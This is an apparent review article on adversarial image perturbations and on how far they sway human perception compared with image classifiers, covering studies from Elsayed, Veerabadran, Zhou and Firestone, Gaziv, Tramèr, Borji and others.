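- **No correct answer.** Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Poor image quality alone would not make them prefer the class the attacker had targeted.

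In the second control, participants chose the targeted class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs. The preference was reliable when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. When the correct answer was available, they made more mistakes with the adversarial pictures than with the flipped controls. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later reanalysed these data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and found a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference in error rates. Accuracy was lower with the adversarial pictures in 61 of the 91 combinations of person and task, as most participants did more than one of the three tasks.

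Elsayed and colleagues suggested that people with more time resist the attack because feedback in the brain corrects their first impression. A later test gives this idea little support. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task online with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% for adversarial pictures and 8.9% for controls with flipped perturbations. The gap of 4.6 points is within the range found for brief viewing, although the two experiments used different people and settings. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that the adversarial perturbations may have hidden parts of the picture that people need to tell cats from dogs. Flipped perturbations would hide different parts, so the control cannot rule this out.

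It is also uncertain whether short exposures make human vision more like a network's. People and networks differ in which images are hard for them. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, conclude that this difference is already present early on, rather than arising only in later processing such as feedback from memory.

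### Two altered copies and no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbations, with ℓ∞ sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. They made these by attacking an ensemble of six networks. During the attack they rotated, shifted and resized the picture so that the perturbation would work on different screens and at different viewing distances.

Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both copies showed the same object, so recognising it did not help them choose. Three experiments, each with almost 400 people, used different pairs. The table uses "cat" as an example class. Its last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how often people chose the copy that the attack had pushed towards the named class, averaged over the four perturbation sizes.

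| Original photograph | First copy | Second copy | First copy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | pushed towards "cat" | pushed away from "cat" | 53–55% |
| Another object | pushed towards "cat" | same perturbation, mirrored left to right | 55–57% |
| Another object | pushed towards "cat" | pushed towards a third class, such as "truck" | 55–57% |

Guessing would give 50%. The preference grew with the size of the perturbation and appeared for every class tested. Even with a perturbation of 2/255, the preference was statistically reliable in all three experiments.

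The results of the first two experiments could have other explanations. Pushing a cat picture towards "cat" might just sharpen it. A mirrored perturbation is as strong as the original but may be less visible, and a follow-up confirmed that the unmirrored copies looked more distorted. It also indicated that people had not based their choices on the distortion.

The third experiment deals with both problems most directly. People were asked to choose the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. If they were just picking the sharper or noisier copy, they would have picked the same one under both questions, but their choices changed with the question. The experiment's weakness is that the question makes little sense when both pictures show an omelette, so people may have interpreted it in different ways.

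The artificial eye from the earlier study turned out to be unnecessary. Veerabadran and colleagues did not find that it reliably strengthened people's preference.

### A preference is weaker than a changed label

The people in these experiments only had to choose between two copies, which is a much more sensitive test than whether they would change the label. Suppose a person's impressions of a vase could be written as class scores, like a network's:

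| Picture | Vase score | Cat score | Label | More cat-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 10 | 1.0 | vase | |
| Second copy | 10 | 1.1 | vase | yes |

A difference of 0.1 in the cat score is enough to determine which copy looks more cat-like, but the score would have to rise by about 9 to change the label. The experiment can therefore detect an influence about a hundredth as large as that needed for a misclassification. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made relatively few errors when they labelled single altered pictures, even at a perturbation size of 16/255.

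The preference is also too small to see in one person's answers, and becomes visible only when researchers combine the answers of hundreds of people. In the third experiment, people chose the predicted copy 52% of the time when the perturbation size was 2/255. Each participant answered 96 questions, not counting attention checks. Someone who guessed throughout would typically choose the predicted copy between 43 and 53 times. If all the questions had used perturbations of that size, the average participant would have chosen it 50 times, which is within that range.

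*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), a plain-language account of the study, reports that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. They did not feel that they were seeing cats in vases, but they had to answer anyway, which lets experimenters detect signals too weak for people to be aware of.

For the same reason, a forced choice is a poor measure of recognition. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test in which people label perturbed digits and CIFAR-10 pictures using ten class buttons and an eleventh marked "Cannot tell". Without the extra button, people who recognised nothing would still be right about 10% of the time. In the experiments with pairs, most answers would probably have been "Cannot tell" if that option had been available.

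### Guessing the network's label

A separate dispute is over whether people can tell how a network will label an adversarial image. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments. In most of them, participants learned that a machine had given some pictures surprising labels, and they had to guess which ones.

Few of the pictures were photographs with faint perturbations. Four of the experiments used "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as objects, such as a round golden blob that AlexNet classified as a bagel. Another used pictures that look like television static. The rest used digits with altered pixels, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with a misleading surface texture.

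Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance, which was between 81% and 98% in every experiment. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often participants agreed with the network on average.

| Pictures and answer options | People above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
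|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns: 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static: pick one of eight pictures to match a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
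| Photographs with a noisy corner: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured objects: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels and 48 pictures, a person who guesses will match the network once on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches, and half of those with exactly one, as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded participants would "agree" with the network by this rule. None of the 335 real participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on even half the pictures.

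The average also hides large differences between pictures. In one of these experiments, people's agreement with the network was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 patterns. According to an appendix to *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, a majority of people chose the network's label for only one picture, a pattern labelled "chainlink fence" that does look like one.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple cues such as colour to rule out unsuitable labels, so they tested the effect of changing the answer options. The network labels one pattern with a fluorescent orange curve "volcano". If the other options are random, "volcano" may be the only one that fits. They instead offered it alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all contain a glowing orange shape. Across ten pictures with four options each, people agreed with the network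 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with similar-looking ones, where guessing would give 25%. The network had chosen its label from 1,000 classes with more than 99% confidence.

The choice of picture mattered just as much. For each of ten classes, the researchers took five patterns that the network labelled with equal confidence and selected the ones that other people had rated most and least like the class. Participants agreed with the network well above chance on the most similar patterns and below chance on the least similar. The researchers also used a gradient attack to make static-like pictures. Participants matched these to the network's labels no better than chance overall, and no single picture was matched significantly more often than chance.

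A final test used 20 patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. If networks and people used the same cues, these patterns should also be easier for people. But when people chose among similar-looking alternatives, they agreed with the networks less often than expected by chance. Two networks chosen at random agreed more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time.

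The answer options influence the result in both sides' experiments. Random alternatives favour agreement with the network, because its label has to beat only labels unrelated to the picture, while similar-looking alternatives favour disagreement. In the final test, Dujmović and colleagues asked 20 people what each pattern looked like and used their answers to guide the choice of competing labels, so the network's label had to compete with descriptions close to people's own. Agreement below chance in this test shows that the network's label is not the one people would choose, but they might still see some resemblance.

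Zhou and Firestone's own interpretation is compatible with this. They distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be it, as a cloud can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one. An image classifier cannot express this distinction because it can only pick the label that fits best. They also doubt that anyone could see the gibbon in the famous panda picture. In their view, such cases reveal little about how people recognise objects, because the perturbation may be too faint for human eyes to detect or even for the screen to display.

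Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight cannot be the main difference between people and networks. The same algorithm produced some patterns that people could match to labels and others that they could not, and there is no reason to think that only the second group depended on invisible details. They also point to attacks that change an object's colour or pose. People see these changes easily but don't treat them as evidence of a different object.

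### Pictures on the boundary between two digits

The experiments so far average over people, but two people can disagree about the same picture. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used networks to produce handwritten digits that people would disagree about. They steered a diffusion model in one of two ways. In the first, a single network had to give two digits, such as 3 and 7, equal probability, which places the picture on that network's decision boundary. In the second, one network had to classify the picture as a 3 and another as a 7. Another program, trained on people's judgements, kept the pictures looking like digits.

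These pictures test whether people become uncertain where networks do. They are not small perturbations of existing pictures, because the diffusion model can generate any shape that produces the required network outputs.

After excluding careless participants, the researchers had 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 pictures. For nearly 80% of the pictures, at least four-fifths of the answers were one or both of the two intended digits. Far fewer pictures divided people between the two digits, even though each digit needed only 10% of the answers for a picture to count as divided. With about six answers per picture, one person choosing the other digit was enough. People were close to unanimous on about half of the pictures. The share of divided pictures depended heavily on the pair of digits. It was more than 35% for 1 and 7 and for 4 and 9, but less than 3% for 7 and 8.

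The networks were poor at predicting which pictures people would disagree about until they were trained on human answers. For one network, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and the spread of people's answers was only 0.08 before this training and 0.74 after it. Networks and people can therefore be uncertain about the same kinds of digit but not the same pictures.

Wei and colleagues then fitted a separate network to each person. These personal networks predicted people's answers about five percentage points better than a network trained on everyone's answers, with improvements for 241 of the 246 people. In a laboratory test with 18 new participants, they used two people's personal networks to draw digits that the two should read differently. The pair gave the two intended digits, in either order, about three percentage points more often than with the earlier pictures. When they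 did, they also gave the answers intended for each of them, rather than swapping them, about 12 points more often. The personal networks thus captured real differences between people, but attempts to make two people read a picture in the intended different ways still usually failed.

In *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026), 20 people judged pictures between a duck and a rabbit, and 20 others judged pictures between an elephant and a rabbit. Each person in the duck and rabbit group made 300 choices, which is enough to detect an individual bias of about six percentage points towards one animal, but too few to detect the two-point bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found with their smallest perturbations.

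### How much sensitivity people and networks share

The clearest comparison comes from giving people and a network the same task. In the third experiment with pairs, at a perturbation size of 2/255, people chose the predicted copy 52% of the time. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. Suppose that a viewer responds to the perturbation in some share s of the trials and guesses in the rest. The predicted copy then wins in a share

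s + (1 − s) / 2

of the trials. For people, s comes to 4%, and for the network it is about 71%, almost 18 times as much. The model is crude, and inattentive participants pull the human figure towards 50%, but inattention would have to be extreme to explain a gap this large.

The brief-exposure experiment supports the same conclusion. The perturbations added 4 to 9 percentage points to people's error rate, while the same kind of attack succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against the two networks outside the ensemble. That experiment used perturbations 16 times as large as the smallest in the experiments with pairs.

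A perturbation's effect on people also correlates only weakly with its effect on networks. In the three experiments with pairs, the rank correlations across pictures between people's preference and that of an outside network were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18. Random variation in people's answers lowers these figures, so the true correlations are probably somewhat stronger.

Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the sensitivity that people and networks share to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, which both pick up. This fits the argument of Ilyas and colleagues that many perturbations contain real evidence for the wrong class. That evidence would then have very little effect on people because the rest of the picture outweighs it. The brain-like structure of convolutional networks is an unlikely explanation, since perturbations made with transformers, which resemble the visual system less,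 swayed people at least as much. When images perturbed with the two kinds of network appeared side by side, people more often chose the transformer's image as closer to the named class. The transformer perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, so they may have worked partly by altering visible shapes.

Veerabadran and colleagues list several possible reasons why people do not share most of the networks' sensitivity to perturbations. People learn from richer experience than a collection of photographs, use their vision for many tasks besides naming objects, represent scenes in three dimensions, and have extensive feedback in the visual system. None of the experiments separates these causes. The size of the gap also depends on the network. Wei and colleagues note that perturbations made with robust networks can disrupt human perception much more strongly, but *Adversarial robustness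 does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) cautions against assuming that such networks sort images as people do.

Both teams that found an effect on people also raised the possibility of misuse, such as altering a photograph to make a politician seem less trustworthy. A weak effect could matter if it reached millions of viewers. But the experiments measured judgements about objects such as cats and trucks, and the smallest perturbations had an effect only when people compared two copies and had to choose one. Newspaper readers see only one copy of a photograph, and nobody has yet shown that such a small perturbation changes what they think of the person in it.

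## Whether adversarially trained networks sort images as people do

Perturbations made with ordinary networks sway people only slightly, but those made with robust networks can change what most people say a picture shows. Robust networks therefore seem to respond to some of the same features as people. However, for many pictures on which people largely agree, robust networks still give a different label.

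### Perturbations that change people's answers

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, made perturbations with four versions of a ResNet-50, one trained ordinarily and three trained adversarially with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They used projected gradient descent to push photographs of nine kinds of animal, including dogs, frogs and crabs, either away from the correct class or towards a particular wrong one. The 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of nine labels.

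The study concentrated on perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 30. Random noise of that length hardly affected people, whose error rate was 13.4% with it and 11.6% without it. Perturbations from the ordinary network also had very little effect. But with perturbations from the network trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the perturbations targeted a specific wrong animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, up to the same length, had no such effect.

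The error rate stayed much the same when people saw the pictures for as long as 800 milliseconds, according to the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the published version of the study. The short exposure therefore does not explain the result.

A perturbation of length 30 is small compared with the distance between two unrelated photographs, which is typically about 130. But it is ten times the size used in the standard ℓ2 test for ImageNet. Spread evenly, it would change every colour value by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps.

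*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) gives a simplified model of why robust networks produce such different perturbations. In this model, one feature indicates the class strongly and many others indicate it weakly. Suppose the strong feature is usually 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, while each of 10,000 weak features averages 0.02 for dogs and −0.02 for cats. An ordinary classifier adds up the weak features, so an attacker can fool it by shifting each one by 0.04, as with the faint pattern in the earlier cat and dog example. Adversarial training teaches the classifier to rely on the strong feature instead, as people do. An attacker then has to change that feature by more than 1, over 25 times as much.

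If this account is right, robust networks should also be able to make pictures easier to recognise. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, perturbed animal photographs to raise a robust network's score for the correct class. They showed each picture for 17 milliseconds to 62 people, who chose from 16 possible answers. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% with perturbations of length 20. Three standard enhancement tools, which adjust properties such as contrast, changed the pictures more but did not help. The network's score also predicted which pictures people would find hard. When people answered correctly for one picture and incorrectly for another, the first had the higher score about 72% of the time. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, extended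 the approach to the visual cortex of macaques, where perturbations made with robust networks shifted activity as predicted.

Even in the 2023 study, people and robust networks did not match completely. People typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as a second robust network did to make the same share of errors. In the targeted attack, the network that guided it almost certainly gave the target label to nearly all the pictures, while people did so only 60% of the time.

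### Pictures that divide robust networks

Shared sensitivity to a perturbation does not prove that people and networks draw the boundary between two classes in the same place. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested the boundaries more directly in November 2026. They took four robust ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers, and searched for pictures that two of them would label differently. If the first network should see class A and the second class B, the search solves

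minimise −log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign. The sum is close to zero only if both networks are nearly certain of their different answers.

The search adjusted the input to BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, instead of changing pixels directly, so the results contain object-like shapes rather than static. In each of up to 500 rounds, the program tried 22 inputs and moved towards the ones that worked best. It needed no gradients, so gradient masking could not interfere with it.

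The eight classes included lions, golden retrievers, race cars and container ships. The researchers obtained three pictures for each combination of six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes, or 1,008 pictures in total. Sixty people each judged 168 of them without a time limit, choosing between the two labels the networks had given. Ten people saw each picture.

The table shows how well different predictors matched an individual person's answer.

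| Predictor | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A network used to make the picture | 48.6–51.3% |
| The majority of the other nine viewers | 85.0–86.8% |
| One of the four networks, on pictures made with two others | 64.6–72.0% |
| One of 17 further robust networks | 60.7–73.2% (average 67.3%) |
| Another single viewer | 81.3% on average |

The study's design largely determines the result in the first row, which looks like the most damaging one. Suppose one network labels a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Each viewer must choose one of these labels, and so agrees with exactly one network. If 70% of answers match the first network, 30% match the second. The two rates always add to 100%, so the average over all the networks must be about 50%, however the viewers answer. The four rates in the study were 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%, which average exactly 50%. The same arithmetic applies to the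 pictures on which all ten viewers agreed, where the networks' rates ranged from 45.3% to 54.5%.

The individual rates were free to vary, however. Reznik and colleagues simulated viewers whose choices followed one network's preferences, with a realistic amount of disagreement among them. That network matched the simulated viewers 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, which would have left the other three averaging about 38%. The real results therefore rule out that only one of the four networks sorts these pictures much as people do. The pictures themselves are also evidence, because wherever most viewers agreed on a label, one of two robust networks firmly preferred the other label.

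The 17 other networks provide a fairer comparison because nobody had used them to make or select the pictures. They agreed with an individual viewer 67.3% of the time, while two viewers agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50% agreement, so the networks' margin above chance was a little more than half that of a second viewer. The gap of 14 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 11.9 to 16.0.

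Even this comparison is not neutral, because the search was for pictures that robust networks disagree about, not ones that people disagree about. The additional networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so the pictures evidently divided robust networks in general. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

Across the 17 networks, agreement with viewers did not correlate significantly with robustness, measured as accuracy under attack, though a sample this small could easily hide a moderate correlation. The study did not test ordinary networks on the pictures, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brings a network closer to people. An earlier experiment by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte suggests that it does. When they made small pictures on which a robust network and an ordinary one disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust network.

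### Near photographs and far from them

The 2023 and 2026 results are compatible, because adversarial training controls a network's labels only within a short distance of the training photographs. It does not directly determine where the boundaries lie farther away.

For example, suppose an image has two values, a and b. People call it a dog whenever b is above 0, and a network calls it a dog whenever b is above a³. Both call a photograph at (0.2, 0.3) a dog, and lowering b by slightly more than 0.3 changes both answers. Anyone who tested only this photograph would conclude that the network and people had nearly the same boundary. At (2, 4), far from the photograph, people still see a dog but the network does not, because a³ is 8.

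Distance is probably only part of the explanation. When Gaziv and colleagues started from random noise instead of photographs, people still chose the target animal 70% of the time. The network could use any features that counted as evidence for the target, and many of those features also meant something to people. The 2026 search instead looked for cases where two networks' criteria diverge, and a network can fail such a search even if it shares many criteria with people.

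The kind of adversarial training also differed. Gaziv and colleagues used networks trained under ℓ2 and found that networks trained under ℓ∞ were much less effective at steering people towards a target. All four networks that made the 2026 pictures were trained under ℓ∞. Testing ℓ2-trained networks on the same pictures would show how much the difference matters.

Reznik and colleagues suggest, as a possible remedy, training classifiers to model what pictures of each class look like as well as to tell the classes apart. This could also influence the boundaries between classes for images very unlike photographs. Such classifiers predicted people's judgements better on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it is still unknown whether they would on ImageNet.

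### When an attack within the limit changes the picture's meaning

Tests of robust accuracy assume that people would keep the original label after any change within the limit. Fort (2025) questioned this for the standard limit of 8/255 in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Fort attacked a defence that examines a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from many layers of a network, then showed a lecture audience two of the altered pictures with a short list of possible classes. Most people labelled the altered picture of a house a road and that of the sea a mountain, as the network had.

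Two pictures cannot show how common this is, and the short list of answers may have encouraged agreement. The attack code Fort criticised had a bug that let perturbations grow far beyond 8/255. Its developers corrected the bug in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024). Some perturbations from the corrected attacks resembled the new class, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others had no visible meaning. The corrected attacks also reduced the defence's accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. A network that is not very robust can therefore still have perturbations that make sense to people.

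Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues provide stronger evidence that attacks within 8/255 can change what people see in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They used AutoAttack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that held the record at the time, and collected the 2,629 test pictures it misclassified. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the attacked pictures. The researchers called a picture valid if at least two of the four raters gave the correct label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

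By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, about 7% of the test set of 10,000. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Most of the others showed no clear object. Assuming the people would have recognised every picture the network got right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be about 90%. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, so most of its errors were on valid pictures.

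All three raters belonged to the research team, and other raters might judge the pictures differently. CIFAR-10 pictures are also so small that the raters mislabelled more than a tenth of the same pictures before the attack. Some of the invalid pictures may therefore have been unclear from the start.

### Labels that stay the same when they should change

A robust network can also fail in the opposite way, by still labelling an image "1" after someone has turned the handwritten 1 into a 7. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls such a picture an invariance adversarial example, meaning that the alteration changes people's label but not the network's.

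They made these pictures from MNIST digits without a network. For each digit, their program found the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and copied some of the differences. Forty people labelled the results. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of raters agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 55 of 100 digits by changing an average of 26 of the 784 pixels. When every pixel could change by up to 0.4, it succeeded on 37 of 100, while a researcher who edited 50 digits by hand succeeded on 88%.

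The table shows how often three networks gave the new label on digits for which people's label had changed.

| Network | A few pixels changed (ℓ0) | ℓ∞ change of 0.3 | ℓ∞ change of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained under ℓ∞, size 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained under ℓ2, size 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

Adversarial training made this failure more common. If a change of 0.35 is enough to turn a particular 3 into a 5, a network that resists every change up to 0.4 must still label that 5 a 3. Defences with a mathematical guarantee can also fail this way. One was proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. Because "correct" in the proof means the label before the change, the guarantee held even though the network's labels matched people's on only 12% of the hand-edited digits.

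A smaller limit would not solve the problem completely. In an ImageNet photograph, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change of ℓ2 length 19. Random noise of the same length was invisible. A network should respond to the first change and ignore the second, so no single ℓ2 limit can separate the changes that matter from those that do not.

Networks can be this excessively robust and still score well because the test digits are so tidy. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8. This clue survives large perturbations but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training brought the networks closer to people, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary network.

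Borji, in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied much larger changes in July 2026. The attack has to move a picture at least a set distance from the original while keeping the network's label correct:

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε and k(x′) = y

On CIFAR-10, the largest ε was 16, which is 32 times the standard ℓ2 test size. At that size the pictures looked like coloured noise, but a ResNet-18 labelled all of them correctly with almost complete confidence. In a pilot test, five people recognised 85% of the original pictures, 37% at ε = 8 and 8% at ε = 16, where they usually chose "Cannot tell".

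The pilot is too small to give precise rates, with only 12 answers at the largest size. People also recognised only 5% of pictures with random noise of the same length, so any change this large makes the pictures unrecognisable to them. Unusually, the network's label stays the same.

The network may still be sensitive to large changes. Borji also tested a second network, a VGG-11, on both kinds of picture at ε = 16, and it labelled 48.5% of the attacked pictures correctly but only 14.5% of those with random noise. The attack apparently adds patterns that count as evidence for the original class, some of which also work on other networks. In this respect, the attacked pictures resemble the fooling images in Zhou and Firestone's experiments.

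Adversarial training offered no protection against Borji's attack. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 withstood 45% of ordinary small attacks, but Borji's attack, at its largest size, kept the network's label unchanged on every picture.
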